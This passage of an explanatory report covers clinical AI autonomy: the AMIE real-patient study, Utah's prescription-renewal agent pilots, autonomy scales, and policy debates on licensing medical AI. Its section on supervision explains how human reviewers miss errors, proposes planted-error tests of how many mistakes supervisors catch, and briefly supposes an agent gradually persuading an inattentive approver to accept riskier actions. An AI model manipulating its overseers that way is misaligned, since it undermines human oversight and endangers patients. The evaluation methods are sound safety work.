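The participants were existing adult patients of the practice who had an urgent appointment about one main problem. Clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who were known to be pregnant, had booked about their mental health, or had no laptop or desktop computer.

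Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE by text from home. One of seven physicians watched the whole chat through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI was causing the patient significant distress or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their clinician. Right after the chat, the supervising physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

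The patient's clinician then received a summary and the transcript, including the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for the researchers, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians read the patient's record, without seeing AMIE's output, and settled on a final diagnosis.

Of 114 people who began, 100 finished the chat. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed. The other two turned out to want to talk about a concern related to pregnancy or mental health, not the reason recorded for their appointment. Most simulated patients have no such undisclosed concern, because the case file determines why they came. Two of the 100 who finished the chat missed their appointment, which leaves 98 for the analysis.

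AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%). Only the 56% figure is comparable with accuracy scores from simulated clinics that accept a single diagnosis.

AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference was a clinician's judgment, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment. If AMIE suggested a pulled muscle and the clinician agreed, AMIE's answer would count as correct whether or not it was. This can't explain the whole result, because accuracy was also high, though somewhat lower, for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test. The 90% also describes AMIE's list, not what patients understood from it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, accuracy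 fell a great deal at that step among members of the public.

### AMIE and the patients' own clinicians

Eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The clinicians could examine the patient and read both the full medical record and the transcript of AMIE's conversation. AMIE had only the typed conversation, so it had reason to consider more diseases and suggest more tests. An AI with access to the record might write more practical plans. Because the clinicians had the transcript, the comparison doesn't show how good their diagnoses would have been without AMIE.

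To hide who had written what, the researchers put all the plans into one format and cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length. The researchers report that raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the raters could partly tell the two sources apart. All eight raters were also study authors, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

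The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE made appointments shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients healthier. The nearest substitute is the clinicians' opinions. They returned surveys for 60 appointments and had read the transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 33 of those 44, they found it helpful for preparing, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. According to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026), one clinician rated a chat as somewhat harmful because the mention of lymphoma, a cancer, might have made the patient anxious.

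### No stops in 98 patients

None of the supervising physicians stopped a chat. This is reassuring, but as with MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, zero events leave room for a true rate above zero. If the chance of a stop is p for each patient, and patients are independent, the chance of seeing none in 98 patients is

(1 − p)^98

If p is 1%, meaning a system needs stopping once in every 100 chats, it has a 37% chance of getting through the study without a stop. If p is 3%, the chance is about 5%. By the usual standard, the study rules out rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. A stricter calculation, which allows for error in both directions, puts the limit at 3.7%.

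The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the limit by dividing three by the number of patients. A rate of 3% across the practice's 1,452 urgent appointments during the study would mean about 44 stops. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a single stop.

Even the 3% applies only to similar patients and supervisors. The study left out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, where a mistake could be most dangerous, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would send someone with a heart attack to hospital. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or bring up claims from the internet. More cautious supervisors might have stopped one or two chats.

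Supervisors also intervened in ways less drastic than a stop. The preprint lists three cases, in which one supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. The published study has a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a false statement by the AI) and clinical clarifications in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats.

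Six in 98 is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 13%. These interventions are better evidence about the need for supervision than the absence of stops is, because a patient who doesn't learn when to go to the emergency department may come to no harm during the chat and still be in danger two days later.

### What the simulations had predicted

The studies with actors correctly suggested that AMIE could hold a competent medical conversation. Physicians who read transcripts of its conversations with real patients rated nearly all of them favourably on every criterion, and higher than physicians had rated its conversations with actors. But AMIE used a much newer language model with the real patients, so the higher ratings don't show that real patients are easier to talk to.

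Actors' ratings were a poorer guide to how patients would feel. Real patients rated AMIE well, but lower than actors had in earlier studies, and the difference was most consistent for trust. Fewer than half felt confident that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect basic limits of testing with actors. An obvious reason for the lower trust is that patients were telling Google's software about their own, sometimes embarrassing, symptoms, while actors were following a script.

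AMIE's lead over physicians also disappeared in the clinic. It had beaten them at diagnosis and planning in text chats with actors, but not when the physicians could see patients in person or remotely and use the medical record. This is consistent with text chat having held the physicians back, but doesn't prove it, because the patients, physicians, AI model and scoring also changed. The one weakness found in the clinic was that AMIE's plans were less practical and more expensive. There was a slight sign of this in the disease-management study, where the physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate investigations.

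The simulations could not have predicted many of the practical problems. Supervisors had to help patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. After 50 chats, the system had become so slow that the researchers switched to a smaller, faster model. Clinicians received the transcripts by email, and 16 of the 60 surveys came from clinicians who hadn't had a chance to read them.

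AMIE's reasoning fit a pattern seen in simulated clinics, where most models ask more questions in the cases they get wrong. When AMIE ended up with a correct list of diagnoses, it was usually on the right track from the patient's first message, and its list improved as the chat went on. When it ended up wrong, further questions didn't help. Its confidence rose in both cases and was unrelated to whether it was right, so an AI like this can't use its own confidence to decide when to escalate to a clinician.

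Researchers could use the data they already have to test much more directly how well simulation predicts performance with real patients. They could turn the 98 patients' records into simulated cases, run the same version of AMIE on them, and see whether it fails on the same cases. The final diagnosis was missing from AMIE's full list for only ten patients, so a comparison of those failures would be imprecise. But AMIE didn't rank the final diagnosis first for 43 patients, which is enough for a rough comparison.

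### Other studies with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues describe several other conversational systems that have talked to real patients, with varying degrees of supervision. Physicians must rate every reply from Mo, a health advice chatbot from the company Alan, within 15 minutes. For Therabot, a therapy chatbot, staff monitored all responses and contacted patients if one was inappropriate or suggested immediate danger. Both studies reported few safety interventions, as the Boston study did. Hippocratic AI's agents escalate to nurses, but do only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis.

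In another study, patients gave their history to a language model before seeing a specialist. The consultations became more efficient, and patients felt that their care was better coordinated. A clinic would care more about these outcomes than about whether the AI named the right disease, but AgentClinic and similar simulations don't measure them. Brodeur and colleagues don't compare any of these results with simulated tests of the same systems, so their work can't show whether simulation would have predicted the results.

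A randomized trial could answer the question the Boston study had to leave open. Some patients would talk to the AI before their appointment, others would receive usual care, and researchers would compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests, time spent and later emergency visits. If the researchers first ran the same AI on simulated cases and recorded their predictions before the trial began, the trial would also test how well the simulation predicts results with real patients.

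## How can the autonomy of a clinical AI be measured?

Measuring a clinical AI's autonomy requires separate evidence for how much it is allowed to do alone, how much it does alone and how much it could safely do alone. For example, the physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston never stopped a chat, but that doesn't show that AMIE could have worked without them.

Permitted autonomy is what laws, contracts and software settings let the AI do without a human's approval. Anyone with access to the documents and code can assess it before the AI is used with patients. Exercised autonomy is the share of its work that the AI finishes without a clinician. Measuring it requires a log of the AI's encounters. Safe autonomy is the share of its work that the AI could finish alone while keeping serious mistakes below a limit chosen in advance. To estimate it, researchers need an independent judgment of each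 case, including those where nobody stepped in.

### A renewal agent in Utah

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has offered patients in Utah an agent that renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The patient proves who they are and picks a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The agent checks the old prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and looks for dangerous drug combinations. It then either recommends a renewal or escalates the request to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* prohibits the agent from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled drugs.

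The agent's permission is meant to expand in three phases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the company will check 10% of the agent's decisions, and in phase three it will check cases at random. Accounts differ on when phase one ends. Medical Economics (2026) reports that it ends after 250 decisions in each drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the threshold as 250 patients. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. In October, a physician still had to approve each one, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol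 az orvos?* (2026).

For now, the agent is allowed to recommend a renewal but not to send it, so the share of requests it completes alone is zero, however good its recommendations are.

### Four scales for permitted autonomy

Permitted autonomy usually comes in numbered levels. None of the four scales below mentions Doctronic, so placing its agent on them takes some interpretation.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they may produce. At L0, a model explains medicine in general terms, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1, it extracts or combines information, for example by listing the medicines in a discharge note. At L2, it gives advice about a particular patient but takes no action. At L3, the top level, it uses software to prepare orders, which a clinician must review before they are sent. Doctronic's agent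 fits L3 in phase one. Once it sends orders by itself, it falls outside the scale, although Ye and colleagues foresee agents that carry out low-risk steps approved in advance. The paper also lists AgentClinic at L3, even though no clinician reviews its doctor agent's decisions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the human's role instead. Their scale covers agents of every kind:

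1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
4. An approver signs off on important actions and solves problems that the agent can't.
5. An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but nothing else.

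Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which in Utah is the patient. But a patient can't approve a prescription, so it makes more sense to ask what the physician does. In phase one, the physician signs every prescription and is therefore an approver, which puts the agent at level 4. In phase two, the agent will escalate only the requests it can't resolve. The physician will still be an approver and the agent will still be at level 4, because an agent at level 5 never asks for help.

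The American Medical Association needs a scale of autonomy because it maintains the codes that American clinicians use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies software as assistive if it presents data for a physician to interpret, augmentative if it derives something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous if it draws its own conclusions. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a physician must decide whether to carry out each recommendation. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes.

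Doctronic's agent would go straight from Level I in phase one to Level III in phase two. It would be at Level II if a physician received an alert and had an hour to cancel each order. The American Medical Association's older text, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, described Level III as software starting an action and leaving the physician to contest it. The new text adds that a physician must oversee the software and review its performance.

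In *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) classify autonomy by who makes the final decision and who is responsible for it. Level 0 is ordinary care without AI. At level 1, clinicians may follow or ignore the AI's suggestions. At level 2, an AI might change the dose of a drug while a doctor continually checks it. At level 3, nobody watches all the time, but the AI calls a human when it is uncertain. At level 4, the AI has no human backup, which Festor and colleagues considered unrealistic in 2021 and perhaps never desirable.

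| Scale | Phase one: a physician approves every renewal | Phase two: the company checks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (L0 to L3) | L3 | Beyond the scale |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | 4, approver | 4, approver |
| American Medical Association (autonomous I to III) | I | III |
| Festor and colleagues (0 to 4) | 1, though review is compulsory | 3 |

The same level number means different things on different scales. On Ye and colleagues' scale, a "level 3" agent needs a clinician's signature for every action, but on the association's scale and Festor and colleagues' scale, it acts without one. The meaning of "autonomous" also varies. The association uses the word for software whose every recommendation needs a physician's decision, while Festor and colleagues write that level 3 is what most people would call true autonomy.

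Festor and colleagues are also the only ones to assign responsibility by level. They place it with the human up to level 2 and with the AI above that. Assigning responsibility to the AI is little help to an injured patient, because patients can't sue software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves patients free to seek legal remedies from the company.

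None of the scales accounts for how much harm a mistake could do. Another Utah agent, from Nolla Health, has prescribed acne creams and gels since October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% once a month. At that last stage, Nolla's agent would be at Level III, the same level as one that renews blood pressure drugs, although the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Festor and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and point out that an AI that mows a lawn badly does much less harm than one that drifts out of its lane on a motorway.

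Feng and colleagues deal with part of this by separating autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency. In phase two, Doctronic's agent would be similar, since it could do very few things but would do most of them unsupervised.

### Reading permissions from code

A contract may forbid something that the software could still do. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, therefore scored agents by reading their source code, without running them. They tried the method on ten applications, none of them medical, built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to each other. They rated each application on five attributes, two for its possible impact (actions and environment) and three for human oversight:

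| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Fixed tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Can reach both that computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, limited length | No limit |
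| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some of these ratings depend mainly on a single setting. In AutoGen, for example, developers choose whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only before it stops, or never asks. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for this attribute, and eight got it for actions.

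Three researchers rated each application. Their overall agreement was fairly good (kappa = 0.64), but their agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the code. Such low agreement would be a serious weakness in medicine, where it matters whether an agent can order a drug or only suggest it.

Inspectors could check whether any path through the code of Doctronic's agent leads to the pharmacy without a physician's approval. They could also check its hard stops, fixed rules that block an action whatever the language model outputs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled drugs without authorization. It also reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system.

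Inspectors can't learn from code whether the physician reads a request before approving it, or what the agent does when a patient gives a strange answer. A human in the loop may also see very little of what the system does. Cihon and colleagues describe systems in which one agent talks to the user while several others work in the background without human input.

### Counting what the agent does alone

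Four counts describe how an agent uses its permission:

- Cases completed alone are those the AI finishes without a clinician. Their share of all cases measures exercised autonomy.
- Interventions, as a share of all supervised encounters, give the intervention rate.
- Missed escalations are cases that needed a clinician but that the AI completed alone.
- Needless escalations are cases that the AI handed over although they didn't need a clinician.

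A log is enough to count the cases the AI completed alone and the human interventions. To count missed and needless escalations, someone has to decide which cases needed a clinician, preferably without knowing what the AI did. This is easier in a simulation, because the people who write the cases can decide in advance.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor agent handles 200 simulated encounters, 40 of which need a clinician. The developers run it with a standard setting and then with a more cautious one, which makes it escalate at a lower level of uncertainty.

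| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 50 | 80 |
| Needed a clinician | 36 | 39 |
| Needless escalations | 14 | 41 |
| Cases completed alone | 150 (75%) | 120 (60%) |
| Missed escalations | 4 | 1 |
| Missed, as a share of cases completed alone | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Missed, as a share of the 40 that needed a clinician | 10% | 2.5% |

The agent's medical knowledge is the same in both columns, so the fall from 75% to 60% doesn't mean the agent got worse. An agent that never escalated would complete 100% of cases alone and miss all 40 patients who needed a clinician.

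The cautious setting catches three more of those patients and causes 27 more needless escalations, or nine for each additional patient caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the cases are. Nine unnecessary calls to a physician are well justified if the patient caught has sepsis, but a busy clinic might reasonably prefer the standard setting if the patient is a month late for a routine blood test.

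Reporting missed escalations both ways is useful because the 2.7% depends on how many patients need a clinician. Suppose 80 of the 200 patients needed one, and the agent still missed 10% of them and needlessly escalated the same share of the others as before. It would then complete about 118 cases alone, and 8 of those (6.8%) would be missed escalations, even though the agent was no worse than before. Both figures are also imprecise with so few cases. Four missed escalations in 150 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

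### From exercised to safe autonomy

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers report risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI handles alone, and risk is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. If missed escalations are the only errors, the agent in the example has a risk of 2.7% at 75% coverage and 0.8% at 60%. Testing more settings would give enough points to plot a curve.

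Safe autonomy is then the highest coverage that keeps the risk under the chosen limit. The standard setting is acceptable if the limit is 3%, only the cautious setting is acceptable if it is 1%, and neither is acceptable if it is 0.5%. No test can determine the limit, because it depends on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.

Ye and colleagues prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of tasks it accepts to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of tasks. Given 1,000 tasks, the selective system would make 2 mistakes and leave 800 tasks to clinicians. The other system would leave only 200 to clinicians, but it would make 160 mistakes, and nobody would know which of its answers were wrong.

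Being selective helps only if the AI's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. Festor and colleagues require this for level 3, and AMIE didn't meet the requirement in Boston, where its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. A more cautious setting would make such an agent escalate more cases, but those cases would be no more likely to be errors than the rest, so coverage would fall and the risk would hardly change. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which simple measures of confidence, such as the probability a model assigned to its own words, were only weakly related to its medical errors. Generating several answers and checking whether they mean the same thing works better, but it takes more computation and is still unreliable on some tasks.

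Some escalations shouldn't depend on the agent's confidence. The company Legion has an agent in Utah that renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it must immediately escalate any patient who is pregnant, shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, has severe side effects, or asks for a human. Simulated patients are well suited to testing these rules. Researchers could have one patient say outright that he is thinking of suicide and another say only that his family would be better off without him, then check whether the agent escalates both.

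Feng and colleagues propose another way to measure how much help an agent needs, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Its autonomy level depends on how much help it needed to pass.

This does not fit well with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because an agent that could pass alone might still be designed to ask before every step. In medicine, the result would also depend on the helper, since an excellent physician could help a poor doctor agent reach the threshold. But the measure would give developers a useful estimate of how much supervision an agent needs, which none of the four scales provides.

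### The first results from Utah

Doctronic must report each month how many requests its agent accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. These figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation above. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

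For every 100 requests, the agent escalated 28, of which 19 were justified and nine were needless. With permission to act alone, it would have completed the other 72, including six or seven renewals (9%) that a physician would have held back. If the reviewers were right, the agent escalated only about three-quarters of the requests that needed a closer look.

The first physician approved 91% of the renewals, but this figure may understate the agent's performance. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. However, the second review could only raise the agent's approval rate, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. A second review of the other 91% might have found some that the first physician approved too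 easily.

Physicians also disagree among themselves. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with its agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the agent but makes agreement a poor basis for strict limits. Legion's agent must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before the company can move to monthly samples. A physician would also fail that test if physicians agree with each other on Legion's patients only as often as Doctronic's reviewers agreed with its agent.

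The severity of disagreements matters as well as their number. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated every disagreement between its agent and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. These results come from a small sample and from the company's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

A bigger weakness is that the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about dizzy spells, the physician might never learn of them and could approve a dangerous renewal. Their agreement would then count as a success. To expose this mistake, researchers could give a simulated patient, played by another agent or an actor, a case file that includes dizzy spells to mention only if asked, and see whether the renewal agent finds out about them.

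Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since the physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. That would be like moving from the cautious setting to the standard one in the example. The agent would make fewer needless escalations, but it would probably miss more necessary ones unless it also got better at telling which cases need escalation. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

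### When nobody steps in

The intervention rate is the easiest of these figures to collect from a supervised AI, and the easiest to misread. A supervisor corrects a mistake only if the AI makes one and the supervisor notices it. Leaving false alarms aside,

intervention rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that the supervisor catches

A rate of 2% could mean that the AI makes a mistake in 2% of encounters and its supervisor catches every one, or that the AI makes a mistake in 20% of encounters and the supervisor misses nine out of ten.

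Clinicians who approve an AI's actions may stop checking them carefully. Ye and colleagues cite research on clinicians who accept too many automated suggestions, or who see so many alerts that they begin to ignore them, and add that long, busy sessions make it hard to keep reviewing critically. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A better AI could make this worse, because a physician who has just approved 300 sound renewals has little reason to read the next one closely.

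Planted errors can show whether a supervisor rarely intervenes because the AI is safe or because the supervisor is inattentive. In a simulation, researchers mix errors in with the AI's own decisions, without telling the supervisor which ones they are, and count how many the supervisor catches. In a hypothetical example, two clinics test different AI agents for renewing prescriptions, each in a simulated record system. At each clinic, a physician reviews 1,000 of the agent's own renewals mixed with 50 that contain planted errors.

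| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own mistakes that the physician stopped | 20 of 1,000 renewals | 20 of 1,000 renewals |
| Planted errors that the physician caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Estimated number of mistakes by the agent | 20 / 0.9, or about 22 | 20 / 0.2, or 100 |
| Estimated number that got past the physician | About 2 | 80 |

Both clinics have an intervention rate of 2%, but the agent at Clinic B makes more than four times as many mistakes, and most of them are not caught.

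The estimate depends on the planted errors, which should be about as hard to notice as the agent's own. If every planted error is a tenfold overdose, the physician will catch nearly all of them and seem more careful than she is. Researchers could reuse mistakes that the agent made in earlier tests. The doctor agent's order to stop antibiotics in the invented encounter with the man with the rash would make a good planted error, because everything else in that encounter looks right.

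Planted errors should also be rare, because a supervisor who keeps finding mistakes will become more alert than in ordinary work. Some of the errors should appear late in a long session. The supervisors should consent beforehand to a study that may include deliberate mistakes. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the real catch rate is probably lower than the measured one. Researchers should also count false alarms, because a physician who rejected every renewal would catch every planted error.

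Feng and colleagues also suggest that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions. Researchers could test for this by attaching a confident, well-written justification to half of the planted errors and comparing how many the supervisor catches with and without one.

Even an attentive supervisor will miss mistakes if they review only a sample. Suppose Doctronic's agent made ten harmful mistakes in 1,000 renewals during phase two. A random check of 10% of the renewals would have about a 35% chance of including none of the mistakes. Even if the check did find one, the patient might already have taken the medicine.

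## How much autonomy should clinical AI have?

If Utah lets Doctronic's agent move to its later phases, it will renew prescriptions that no physician has read. Whether it should do so depends on how often it makes mistakes, what happens to patients who can't get an appointment, and whether a physician who checked the renewals would catch those mistakes or add new ones.

The published positions range from licensing AI as an independent practitioner to requiring a clinician's approval for every important step. Nearly all of them would let AI do some things alone and leave others to humans, so they differ less than they seem to.

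### A licence to practise

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel start from the shortage of doctors in the United States. They define autonomous clinical AI as agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case, and propose that such agents earn a licence, much as doctors do.

Bergman argued in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that making up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians requires letting AI handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision. AI can also help existing clinicians see more patients, but Bergman said the number of clinicians limits this gain, and the heavier load may worsen burnout.

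His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic for a supervised period, like a resident, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence of one or two years for a defined set of tasks in that clinic. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. A new federal office would run the system, and states would have to accept its certificates.

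The licensed AI in this example would have less freedom than Doctronic's agent will have in phase two, when that agent can send renewals to a pharmacy by itself. Bergman also says routine cases might end immediately. That could work for a patient who needs only advice, but one who needs antibiotics would still have to wait for a clinician.

The exams are the weak part of the proposal. Models do worse when they have to question the patient, so a high exam score is little evidence of how an AI would run a visit. Bergman relies on the supervised period to address this. He calls testing on a clinic's own patients "nonnegotiable" and cites a sepsis prediction tool as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over to them. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on the clinicians who review the cases, and they may miss errors.

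*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar and Ariel Stern, proposed licensing AI. Bressman worries about the long-term effects on those clinicians. He told Penn LDI that researchers should study whether doctors lose skills, or never acquire them, when AI does the work. Young doctors who never learn to take a good history will be poor judges of whether an AI has taken one.

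Lawmakers have gone further than either proposal. Bressman and colleagues were responding to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe medicines without a human's approval. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for American states, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider.

The shortage argument works best for the rural clinic. It gives no reason to replace a physician who is available, since doing so requires the stronger claim that AI alone gives better care. Emanuel made that claim in August 2026, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They disagreed with Wachter, one of Emanuel's two co-authors on the licensing proposal, who expects physicians with AI to give the best care and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

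### Teammates and supervised assistants

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology*, argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors. The AI would search large amounts of data, spot patterns and draft documents, while the clinician would supply context, ethical judgment and accountability. Its best examples are modest, such as Abridge, a program that listens to a visit and writes the notes. In one survey-based study, clinicians who used Abridge spent 43% less time on documentation.

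The case against autonomy is less convincing. The commentary describes AMIE as a system with unlimited time and no real patients, but the chats with actors had a time limit, and AMIE has since talked to real patients. The commentary also relies on a Stanford study of diagnosis by teams of AI agents, in which a team made up of the best agent for each subtask reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a team of weaker agents that worked together better. That result is useful for building such teams, but it doesn't show that a human would improve either one, because the study compared AI teams with each other.

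*Beyond autonomy* accepts that AI can work alone on simple, common, low-risk classification tasks. Its example is ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its disagreement with Bergman and colleagues is therefore mostly about how far autonomy should extend beyond such tasks.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, want agents to support clinicians under supervision, with limits on which patients an agent deals with, which actions it may take and how much risk a decision may carry. An agent that monitors patients after surgery could fetch laboratory results and look for trends by itself, but would have to consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. A hospital could widen the limits after formal testing, but clinicians would remain accountable throughout.

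This could leave a clinician answering for decisions she had little chance to check. Dinc and Ardic cite an article whose title refers to the risk of clinicians becoming "liability sinks" for AI. Their remedy is a detailed log of which guidelines the agent consulted, which options it rejected and who approved each action. The log would be more useful to an investigator after an accident than to a busy physician beforehand. g-AMIE's wordy notes already slowed reviewers, and a full record of an agent's reasoning would be even longer.

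The American Medical Association also wants physicians to stay in charge. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people probably wouldn't if a doctor were available. The choice is much harder for someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for three weeks.

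### Ethical safeguards in place of a supervisor

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) expect that AI agents will soon make clinical decisions with little or no real-time human oversight. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, they ask what would make such agents acceptable.

In one hypothetical case, a 67-year-old with pancreatic cancer that has spread wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds, even though two kinds of treatment have failed. If an AI agent recommends palliative care, it overrides the patient's clear wish. If it gives a third treatment, the side effects may kill the patient. Better medical knowledge wouldn't settle the choice, because the two options serve different values.

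Bisson and colleagues propose that the agent consult an ethical reasoning module, software that challenges its decisions and records the trade-offs. The agent would also use a profile of the patient's wishes and beliefs, which the patient could update. Hospital ethics committees would get tools for reviewing its decisions, and an international group would maintain a public set of ethical test cases. Regulators would run time-limited trials in real clinics. A human would have to step in whenever a decision crossed a preset threshold, such as a high level of risk or an irreversible outcome.

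The last of these safeguards matters most, because the cancer patient's treatment would cross any sensible threshold and a human would make that decision after all. In practice, the proposal removes supervision mainly from less dangerous decisions, which brings it close to Dinc and Ardic's position.

Bisson and colleagues propose the ethical module but do not test it. If the module runs on a language model similar to the agent's, it may miss the same problems the agent misses, just as models used as judges often favour answers from their own model family. Bisson and colleagues also propose that regulators approve the module and that agents be tested before and after release. The records they propose would let an ethics committee spot a bad pattern, but only after the agent had treated several patients that way.

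### Does a physician's review make an AI safer?

Emanuel and colleagues think human review will soon make clinical AI less safe, whereas supporters of supervision assume it makes AI safer. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who reviews its decisions will probably make them worse. According to Physicians Practice (2026), they expect autonomous AI that outperforms humans to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

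Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. A reviewer corrects some of the AI's wrong decisions but also changes some right ones to wrong ones:

accuracy with review = accuracy alone + (e × c) − ((1 − e) × s)

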